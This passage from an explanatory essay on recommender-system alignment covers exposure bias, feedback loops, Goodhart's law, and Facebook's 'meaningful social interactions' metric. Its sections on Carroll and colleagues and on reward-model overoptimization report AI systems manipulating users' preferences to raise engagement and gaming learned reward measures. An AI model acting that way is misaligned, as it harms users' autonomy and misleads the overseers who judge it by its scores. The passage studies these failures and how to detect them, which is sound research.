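| Council budget | 60% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Village bus route | 20% | 90% | 0.25 |

Only the football match scores above 0.40, and it came last in the vote. The method prevents city readers from outvoting the villages, but it gives little weight to what editors and publishers want. The app could require approval from all three groups instead, but that would give 20 editors a veto over 10,000 readers.

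With NAILS, the app would set shares for the whole feed. Assume that its model currently gives crime 50% of the probability, sport 30%, local government 15% and small publishers 5%, and that the editors choose a target of 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. The method multiplies each small publisher's score by 4 and each crime story's by 0.6. For two readers, the percentages become:

| | Crime | Sport | Local government | Small publishers |
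|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, before | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| First reader, after | 45 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Second reader, before | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Second reader, after | 5 | 3 | 25 | 67 |

If the app always puts the most probable category at the top, the first reader still sees crime there and the second still sees small publishers. If the app draws stories at random according to these probabilities, the first reader will see a small publisher one time in ten instead of one in fifty. Retraining the model on more examples from small publishers could have a similar effect, but its size would be harder to predict.

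For this feed, the explicit shares seem the best starting point, because small publishers can see the 20% and argue for more. It would be better for representatives of the three groups to vote on that figure than for the editors to set it. Readers' clicks could then determine which stories each person sees within the shares, and agreement across viewpoints could determine which corrections appear under disputed articles.

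Bus passengers who don't use the app would still provide no rankings, ratings or clicks. A target for transport news could serve them, but someone at the app would have to think of setting one.

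## When the recommender shapes its own data

A recommender decides which items people can react to, and its operator trains the next version on those reactions. The data may misrepresent what people want because it mostly covers items the system already expected them to like. A news app, for example, has no record of what a daily reader would have thought of the stories it didn't show her. What people see may also change what they want. Statistical methods can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample, but an operator can't use them to determine whether a change in someone's preferences was good.

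### Correcting for what people saw

Suppose 200 people use a film service. Half of them are horror fans who would rate a new horror film 5, and the other half would rate it 1. The service shows the film to 80% of the fans and 10% of the others, and everyone who sees it rates it. The operator receives 80 fives and 10 ones, so the observed mean is 4.56, although it would be 3 if all 200 people rated the film. This is exposure bias, the error of treating reactions to what a system showed as if they represented all users and items.

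Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare recommending a film to treating a patient, since in both cases we learn the outcome only for people who received the treatment. They borrow a correction from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. A rating's propensity is the probability that it appears in the data, here 0.8 for a fan and 0.1 for anyone else. Inverse propensity scoring divides each observed rating by its propensity, adds up the results and divides by the number of people, including those who never saw the film:

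estimated mean = (80 × 5 / 0.8 + 10 × 1 / 0.1) / 200 = (500 + 100) / 200 = 3

Each fan who rated the film stands for 1.25 fans, and each of the ten other raters stands for ten people. The method is right on average because a rating with propensity p appears a fraction p of the time and counts 1/p times when it does, so on average it counts p × 1/p = 1 time.

The same weights can correct a test of how well a model predicts ratings. Schnabel and colleagues tried this on a partly artificial dataset in which they knew every user's rating of every film. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, in a pattern that imitated which ratings people really give, and estimated the average error of several deliberately flawed models. Two of them show the problem well:

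| Flaw in the model | True error | Estimate from revealed ratings | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 5 stars for some 1-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts 5 stars for some 4-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The model that mistakes terrible films for excellent ones is the worse of the two, but it looks far better on the revealed ratings because people seldom rate films they would hate. Applying the weights ranks the two models correctly.

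### What the correction needs

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities in this test because they had set them. A platform knows them if it randomizes what it shows and records the probabilities. If people find films for themselves, the platform has to estimate the propensities. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) mentions two standard statistical models for this, naive Bayes and logistic regression.

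If the estimated viewing rates are wrong, the corrected mean will be wrong too. An operator who believed that 20% of the non-fans had seen the horror film would calculate a mean of 2.75. He could notice this mistake because the weights should add up to about 200 people but would add up to only 150. If he instead assumed 60% for the fans and 15% for the others, he would get a mean of 3.67, and this check would miss the error because the weights would add up to exactly 200.

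Every propensity must also be above zero. If the service shows the film only to fans, the log contains only fives, and weighting can't recover the ratings that other viewers would have given. A feed that always shows the highest-scoring items has the same problem, because it collects no feedback on the rest of its catalog.

Very small propensities are nearly as bad. If the service gave each of the 100 non-fans a 1% chance of being shown the film, there would be a 37% chance that none of them saw it. With 80 ratings from fans, the estimate would then be 2.5. It would be 3 if one non-fan saw the film and 3.5 if two did. The estimates would average 3 over many repetitions, but the operator gets only one estimate.

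Random choice makes the propensities known, which also helped in the Twitter value model, where notifications were sent at random. But it is an inefficient way to learn when there are many items. If a feed gave 1% of its places to posts drawn at random from 1,500 candidates, a post that the ranking would never choose would have a 1 in 150,000 chance of filling any given place, and a single like for it would count as 150,000 likes. An operator would probably do better to randomise among items that already score fairly well and accept learning little about the rest.

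Even perfect weights only correct for which reactions appear in the data. If people click on misleading headlines, the weighted data will still include those mistaken clicks, in the correct proportion.

An operator also should not always remove every kind of selection. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that when the data consists of clicks or views, the system is trying to predict users' own choices. In that case, only the system's influence on those choices distorts the evidence.

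### Training on the system's own output

Exposure bias can grow when a platform retrains its recommender on data that the previous version helped to produce. Suppose a listener enjoys folk and jazz equally. A music service plays her ten songs of each, and by chance she likes six of the jazz songs and four of the folk songs. If the service then plays only jazz, the next log will contain likes for jazz and no data about folk, so retraining can't reveal the mistake.

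Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop with communities of 100 users, adding ten new items at each step. Each user then picked the item with the highest score, calculated by multiplying her liking for the item by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list. She therefore chose the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if she liked it more than six times as much. The team compared four ordinary kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that was given the true value of every item to every user.

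Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar things. The researchers therefore looked only at similarity beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

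When the system trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it retrained at every step, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and this excess kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

Preferences never change in this simulation, so the growing similarity must come from what the system shows and what it learns from the results. This makes the mechanism clear but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform. The simulated users are very sensitive to an item's position, although Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other position formulas. The simulated users also know about 98% of an item's value before they choose it, which leaves almost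 no room for clickbait. In a preliminary test, weighting the data made users less alike and raised the value they got, so exposure bias probably caused at least part of the problem.

Real platforms can measure their influence on the log by experiment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one that Netflix ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix showed each group titles from one category, such as television series, more often than usual, in place of randomly selected titles from outside the category. Because users were assigned to groups at random, differences in viewing between the groups reflect the recommendations, not the users' tastes. The researchers used the experiment to check whether their statistical model, which relies on ordinary variation in recommendations, had correctly identified the effect of recommendations on viewing.

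Some evidence also suggests that a loop can be broken. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who gave automated accounts the browsing histories of real YouTube users. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon adapted. But the accounts were programmed to switch, and a person who sees mostly extreme videos may never try to.

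On X, the recommender shaped its own data by influencing which accounts people followed. Gauthier and colleagues also examined what people who had switched to the algorithmic feed would have seen in a chronological one. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common there than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The algorithm doesn't select posts in a chronological feed, so the difference came from the accounts people had begun to follow. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison relies on the minority of participants who installed a browser extension.

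None of these experiments compared a recommender trained once with one retrained many times, so the growing similarity that Chaney and colleagues found remains a prediction from simulation.

### Predicting a change in preferences

Propensity scoring treats each person's opinion of an item as fixed, so an operator needs a different method if recommendations change those opinions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting such changes before launching a new recommender.

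The main concern is recommenders that plan ahead. A myopic recommender picks items based on the immediate reaction it predicts. One trained by reinforcement learning (RL), a trial-and-error method for maximising total reward over time, can also score better by changing the user. If devoted fans of one genre click more reliably than people with broad tastes, turning someone into a devoted fan raises future engagement. This can happen without anyone intending it. Ordinary metrics wouldn't reveal it, because a user whose preferences the system has completely changed still counts as a success if she stays engaged.

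The method has four steps:

1. The operator collects past records of which items users saw and which they chose.
2. A model learns to estimate a user's next preferences from her history. Since nobody observes preferences directly, the researchers assume a formula that connects preferences to choices, and fit the model so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones.
3. The operator simulates the new recommender. It proposes a list, the model predicts a choice, and both become part of the history from which the model estimates the next preferences.
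4. The operator compares the resulting preferences with a baseline of changes that it considers safe.

Carroll and colleagues suggest two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They then train a recommender to maximise:

value by current preferences + a × value by initial preferences + b × value by natural preferences

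In their experiments, a and b are both 1. The value of the chosen items, added up over a simulated history, was:

| Judged by | Myopic | RL | RL with the new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| **Sum** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **16.05** |

Plain RL achieved the most engagement with items that users would initially have considered worthless. The myopic system changed preferences in the same direction, but less. RL with the new objective largely avoided this shift, but its engagement was 30% lower than plain RL's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might consider it substantial.

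These results assume that the system knows exactly how preferences change. When the team used the learned model instead, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful one. For a plain RL system trained in simulation, the model estimated a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. It also estimated the items' value under natural preferences as 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. An operator with only the learned model would have thought that users would mildly like these items without the system's influence, when they would have disliked them.

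The researchers ran the whole test in simulation. They made users more predictable in certain regions of the space of possible preferences, which gave the RL system an incentive to shift their preferences toward those regions. They acknowledge choosing a setting in which the system would act on that incentive. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can detect this kind of manipulation, but not that real recommenders engage in it.

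### The choice of baseline

Much depends on the baseline. Suppose a listener now values a folk song at 6 and a pop song at 4. Feed P would play her pop, and after a year she would value a pop song at 9. Feed F would play her folk, and she would come to value a folk song at 7. With a random recommender, her tastes would drift to 4 for folk and 7 for pop.

| A song after a year, judged by | Feed P (pop) | Feed F (folk) |
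|---|---|---|
| The preferences that the feed produces | 9 | 7 |
| Her initial preferences | 4 | 6 |
| Her natural preferences | 7 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **20** | **17** |

With equal weights, the objective favours pop. If her initial preferences count more than 2.5 times as much as each of the others, it favours folk. More data about her listening might improve the numbers in the table, but it couldn't determine that weight, because setting it means deciding how much authority a person's earlier preferences should have over her later ones.

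Each baseline also has its own bias. Judging by initial preferences counts everything a person learns to enjoy as damage. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

Their ideal for natural change is a user who could survey all the available content and fully control how her tastes developed. A random recommender is a poor substitute because it reflects whatever is in stock. If 70% of the songs on a service are pop, it will play mostly pop, and musicians may have recorded those songs because earlier recommenders rewarded pop. In the simulation, users of the random recommender also drifted, away from where RL pushed them, and treating that drift as natural is a decision to trust it.

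Carroll and colleagues make a fairly modest claim for these baselines. They list some changes they are willing to trust and suggest that operators investigate any recommender that departs far from them. An imperfect baseline can be helpful as an alarm, even if it sometimes flags a harmless change, such as a listener discovering opera. Using it as a training objective is harder to justify, because the system will then steer people towards the baseline without anyone checking individual cases.

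### Evidence from real users

In a simulation, researchers can see everyone's true preferences, but only because they made those preferences up. Experiments with real people avoid assumptions about how minds change, but they measure only a few outcomes over a limited time.

Liu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with YouTube's own recommendations. Participants watched one video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. In the slanted version, three of the four options shared the political direction of the video just watched and one opposed it. The balanced version offered two of each. Participants answered questions about their views a week before and right after watching. The team ran this experiment three times, with about 2,500 people each time. In a fourth experiment, people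 watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Altogether, 8,883 people took part.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those chosen by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. But people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted site offered more videos from one side. Anyone who read the two sites' logs as records of taste would conclude that the slanted site had more partisan users, even though users were assigned to the sites at random.

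The recommendations hardly changed attitudes, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most estimates did not differ significantly from zero, although the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. Liu and colleagues also report no substantial effect from increasingly extreme videos.

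This is good evidence that a single session of slanted recommendations does not radicalise large numbers of people. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, against a median of 101 seconds in comparable experiments the team reviewed. The evidence about years of use is weaker. An effect of 0.01 per session would have been too small to detect, but would reach 0.1 after ten sessions if it accumulated. The study could also have missed effects on a small minority. If 1% of participants had moved by 0.5, the average would have changed by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues explicitly leave both possibilities open.

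The experiment on X lasted seven weeks, long enough for some effects to accumulate. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on questions about policy and current events, while switching it off had no comparable effect on the views of those who already used it. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may explain why an earlier study found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. The algorithm might already have influenced people's views and the accounts they followed before the switch.

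However, the two groups on X differed somewhat. The algorithmic feed was the default, so the 24% who started with the chronological one had chosen it deliberately, and such people may respond differently. X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts at the time, so the result may reflect the persuasive effect of those posts more than the effect of recommenders in general.

Neither experiment tests Carroll and colleagues' prediction. Their model is about what people want to watch, whereas Liu and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues mainly measured political opinions. Someone can develop a taste for angrier videos without changing her mind about the minimum wage. To test whether recommenders change people's tastes, a platform could randomly assign people to two recommenders for a year, then offer everyone the same items and compare the two groups' choices. Stray and colleagues list the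 causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems.

### Which preferences count

Suppose a platform runs such a test. In January, 40% of users in both groups say they want more political posts. In December, the figure is 55% in the group with a new ranking and 45% in the group with the old one. The new ranking accounts for 10 of the 15 points, and the other 5 would have happened anyway. But the platform still doesn't know whether to give people the feed they wanted in January or the one they want in December.

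*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) expresses this disagreement mathematically. The usual model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function that scores every step. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each state a person's preferences may be in, so the same step can score well under one and badly under another. It argues that when preferences can change, existing methods for aligning AI systems with human wishes may systematically encourage those systems to influence people in questionable ways.

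The later preferences belong to the person who will use the feed today, which is a reason to go by them. Overriding them means telling an adult that she doesn't really like what she likes. But the recommender helped produce those preferences, so an operator who accepts them without question lets the system improve its score by changing the people who judge it.

Earlier preferences don't have that defect, but they can be uninformed, and if they always prevailed, nobody could develop a new interest. They also aren't always available or healthy. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should deny a user the dieting videos she wants when it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research suggests the videos would harm her. Her preferences when she opened her account may be no better a guide than her current ones.

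If a feed suits both a person's earlier and later preferences, there is little to dispute. If it suits only one, it matters how the preferences changed. One user asks for an introduction to opera and comes to love it. Another wanted the news but let autoplay take him, night after night, to videos about celebrity feuds, which he now prefers. Both users could have the same scores before and after the change. A platform can record whether a user asked for a change, tell her that her feed has shifted, and let her go back. Going back may also mean unfollowing accounts that the recommender led her to.

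## What happens when the proxy is optimized

A metric can stop tracking the goal even if nobody's tastes change. An operator checks the metric on its existing feed, but ranking by the metric changes the feed. Unusual items rise to the top, and publishers notice what ranks well. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. An operator needs to know which mechanism is involved, because a remedy for one may not work for another.

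### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. In the simplest model, an item's score M is its value G plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected value of an item with score m is:

expected value = m × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of the error)

With equal variances, an item that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. It is about nine times as likely to be fairly good (1.5) and fairly lucky (1.5) as to be superb (3) with no luck. If an operator shows the top 1% of items by this metric, their average score will be 3.8 but their average value will be 1.9. The average value would be 2.7 with a perfect metric and zero with random selection.

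Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric avoids this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to expect less of high scores. These claims are compatible. Halving every score makes the forecasts accurate but leaves the order of the items, and so the feed, unchanged. The correction changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new post scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and an older post, seen by thousands of people, scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 1.5 and 1.6, so the older post should rank first.

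The damage is much worse if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model and finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, score and value are negatively correlated among the top items. As a simplified example, suppose a metric is exactly right for 99% of videos and a logging fault adds 10 points to the other 1%. The affected videos will fill the top 1% of the ranking, but on average they will be no better than videos picked at random.

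Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the system outside the range in which anyone checked the metric. Suppose the value of a session lasting t hours is 4t − t², and an operator has only ever observed sessions of up to an hour. A straight line, 3t, fits those sessions well:

| Hours | Value predicted by the line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
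| 4 | 12 | 0 |

Here the operator's model was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant add a second case, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. Ten comments under a family photo probably mean that friends are talking, but studying family photos would not have revealed that ten thousand comments probably mean that strangers are arguing.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts grading them on the number of questions they ask. On a social network, friends comment on each other's posts because they are close, so a feed designed to increase commenting may not bring people closer.

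In the adversarial form, other people exploit the proxy to pursue their own goals. Some respond to a reward, as in the (possibly untrue) story of the colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Publishers who earn money from reach have a similar incentive to exploit the metric a platform ranks by. Others need no reward from the platform. A propagandist with a hundred equally useful messages can publish the five most likely to start an argument, and a platform that ranks by comments will spread them.

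### What an incomplete objective leaves out

These four mechanisms explain how a proxy fails but not how much harm follows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than not optimizing at all. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can describe only some of the attributes to the machine, which then improves those without limit and gives no weight to the rest.

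One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a start with high diversity and well-being, as in a chronological feed. With 1, 1, 7 and 7 as illustrative starting values, optimization goes like this:

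| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises, peaks and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this by each attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource allocated to it. At the start, revenue and engagement quality are scarce, and a little more attention given to them adds seven times as much utility as it would if given to diversity. Midway, all four attributes have equal sensitivity. After that, shifting more attention to revenue and engagement quality lowers utility, but nothing in the proxy stops the shift.

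By their first theorem, if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little further to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher. In the example the minimum is zero, so the loss is modest. The second theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Optimization will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

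The proof starts with the set of all possible states at or above a chosen level of utility. One of these states has the highest proxy score. Shifting a little from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes produces another possible state with a higher proxy score. This new state can't be in the set, so its utility must be below the chosen level. A machine that keeps raising the proxy will therefore leave the set permanently.

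This argument works only if the set contains a state with the highest proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ensure this with a compactness condition, which roughly means that any sufficiently large change is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition would hold.

A real recommender may fail to meet the conditions in several ways. The model assumes that improving an omitted attribute always takes resources away from the proxy. But if users abandon a feed that makes them miserable, as they do in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, revenue can't keep rising while well-being falls, and the operator has a financial reason to protect well-being. Many feeds also waste attention. Removing spam, for example, can improve all four attributes at once, so a platform with a lot of spam doesn't yet have to trade one attribute for another. Diversity can't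 fall indefinitely, because it reaches its minimum when a feed shows only one kind of content. And a recommender picks from a finite stock of posts, although publishers will produce more of whatever it promotes.

The theorem shows how an incomplete objective can fail, but it doesn't imply that every engagement-based feed is worse than no ranking. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) reports a similarly mixed result from a toy simulation. Its simulated users either cooperate or cheat, and they look for a new contact only when their current one cheats them. If engagement means the number of new contacts, a recommender maximizes it by introducing users to cheats. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement generally, but not always, left the simulated society worse off than those trained to increase cooperation.

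The theorem optimistically assumes that designers measure the attributes in the proxy perfectly. An operator that measures engagement quality by counting comments has an objective that is noisy as well as incomplete.

### Whether a learned measure escapes

An operator could try to avoid the theorem by learning the objective from people's judgments. When someone says that an article was worth her time, she may be responding to its accuracy, its tone and other things that no engineer listed. If a model fitted to such answers responds at least slightly to every attribute that matters, the proxy omits none of them, so the theorem no longer applies.

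Escaping the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result, however. In the recommender example, suppose a learned measure gives revenue and engagement quality their full weight of 1, but underrates diversity and well-being:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Total utility after full optimization |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 20 |

The starting utility was 16, so a measure with a weight of 0.1 on the neglected attributes still does harm. The break-even weight is one seventh. At half the correct weight, users get three quarters of the possible improvement. This is fairly encouraging for soft metrics, because a measure with large errors can still be useful as long as it doesn't nearly ignore something important.

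What a learned measure nearly ignores depends on the data. Readers can't report effects they don't notice, such as a rumour's effect on the person it concerns, so the labels won't include those effects. The labels also come from the old feed, so if hardly any of its posts were hostile, the model has had little chance to learn how much people mind hostility.

A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses this problem in reward models, which are trained on judgments of quality and then used to improve a language model's answers. Because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. A measure of article quality could fail in the same way, even if no engineer put length in the objective.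 The flaw would be harder to find than one in a written formula, because detecting what a model has learned from its training examples takes deliberate tests. The paper does not address deliberate manipulation because the language models of the time weren't capable of it, but recommender systems have always had publishers who are.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's product managers. Until then they had tried to show users relevant content, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. Zuckerberg cited research that such contact was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The Wall Street Journal report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes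 internal documents that point to another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

The company summed up the new goal, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, in a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

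Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook gave reactions five points because it took them as a sign of a greater emotional impression than a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Despite its name, the score was a hard metric, because its rules did not measure whether an interaction had been meaningful.

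MSI worked as a business measure. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. An internal note from November 2019, quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT, also credited MSI with quickly helping engagement. Content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful.

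Three kinds of evidence suggested that the change had made feeds worse. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, and many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. The share reporting the highest satisfaction rose slightly, however, so the result may have depended on the question. Researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. Finally, publishers and politicians complained. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook about a post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated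 that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

The complaints deserve some caution. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, which had fallen, and a political party that has turned nasty may be glad to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also mention a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed the clashes over Catalan separatism and could have happened under any ranking. Nieman Lab made the same point about data from the tracking company NewsWhip, which showed divisive topics and "angry" reactions dominating many pages about 14 months after the change. The strongest evidence is Facebook's own test, in which staff reduced one component, "downstream MSI", that had boosted posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. The change reduced the spread of false content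 in posts about civic matters and health.

Facebook mostly responded to the broader claim that it had caused the world's divisions. A spokesperson told Fox Business that a ranking change was not their source and that the goal of Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) was in its name. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterizations in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed the criticism more directly when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Partisan divisions could be decades old, as the company said, and MSI could still have rewarded people for inflaming them.

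The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that the extra points Facebook gave to reactions had pushed provocative posts into people's feeds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence. That is right for Facebook as a whole, but the overall ratio is weak evidence about political posts, where anger may be the usual reaction.

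The comments probably mattered more than the "angry" reactions. Under the original point values, a friendly post with 120 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 4 significant comments would earn 290 points, while an inflammatory post with 20 likes, 10 "angry" reactions and 20 significant comments would earn 670. With "angry" reactions worth zero, the inflammatory post would still earn 620, and the friendly post would score higher only if a significant comment were worth less than about 9 points.

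Facebook later reduced the emoji points. By September 2020 a reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, and the Cato Institute reported in 2021 that "angry" earned nothing. The change to downstream MSI took longer. Facebook applied it to civic and health content in spring 2020. When the executive Anna Stepanov proposed extending it, she reported Zuckerberg's view as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company did not announce until August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content, a move prompted partly by user surveys.

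### Choosing weights when publishers respond

Facebook's points failed partly because publishers could earn them so easily. The model in *Choosing the Right Weights* adds this problem to the choice between informative and predictable signals. Milli and colleagues consider how faithfully a behaviour reflects value, how noisy the predictions of it are, and how robust it is to strategy, meaning how hard it is for publishers to provoke.

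In the model, two publishers compete for one user's attention, and each can put effort into making a behaviour more likely without improving the item. The effort a publisher puts into a behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by the difficulty of provoking it. If clicks and saves have equal weights and a save is four times as hard to provoke as a click, publishers put four times as much effort into clicks. The difficulty is the same for both publishers, so their efforts are equal and cancel out, leaving the better item as likely to come first as if neither had made any effort.

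The best weights for users depend only on faithfulness and noise, not on how easily publishers can game a signal. Ease of gaming matters a lot for publishers, though, because all the effort they put into it is wasted. They do best when the platform gives more weight to behaviours that are faithful and hard to provoke. They waste the most effort when the noise is moderate. If rankings are nearly random, effort achieves nothing, and if they are nearly perfect, the weaker publisher can't catch up, so in both cases neither publisher tries very hard.

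Peretti described this kind of waste when he wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". But his complaint also shows a gap in the model, which assumes that gaming leaves an item's value unchanged. A party that shifts to attacks gives its readers something worse. The model also assumes that gaming is equally hard for every publisher. If one publisher writes insults easily and another finds them distasteful, their efforts won't cancel out, and the feed will favour the first. If either assumption fails, users have reason to care how easily publishers can game a signal. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their result for users would fail if effort improved the items, and the same reasoning applies when effort makes them worse.

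A platform may also have to choose between signals that closely reflect what users value and signals that are hard to manipulate. A comment from a close friend is probably worth more than a like, but anybody can provoke comments with an outrageous claim. Saves, such as keeping a recipe to cook later, are harder to provoke, but only some kinds of content are worth saving. Few people save anything, so a system may also predict saves poorly.

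Manheim suggests several ways to make a metric harder to game: keeping it secret, adding randomness, combining several measures, and choosing the exact measure only after people have acted. Secrecy seems the weakest of these for a recommender, because publishers can learn from their own results. Spanish political parties worked out, without seeing any code, that harsh attacks got the most engagement. "You use what works," they told Facebook's researchers. Secrecy also prevents honest outsiders from checking the weights, and Manheim warns that it can harm fairness and trust.

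Combining measures has a clearer benefit. In the model of score and noise, an item that scored 3 had an expected value of 1.5. If it averages 3 on two equally noisy measures, its expected value rises to 2, provided the errors are independent. But comments, reshares and angry reactions all rise when a post starts a fight, so a platform gains little protection by adding them up.

### Treating the objective as evidence

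Perhaps the system should take its objective less literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine treat the objective it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted. A designer tests an objective in the situations she has in mind and keeps it if the behaviour looks good. Her choice is therefore informative about those situations and may say nothing about others. If w is the true set of weights and s the stated set, the probability of w given s is:

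P(w | s) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(s)) / Z(w)

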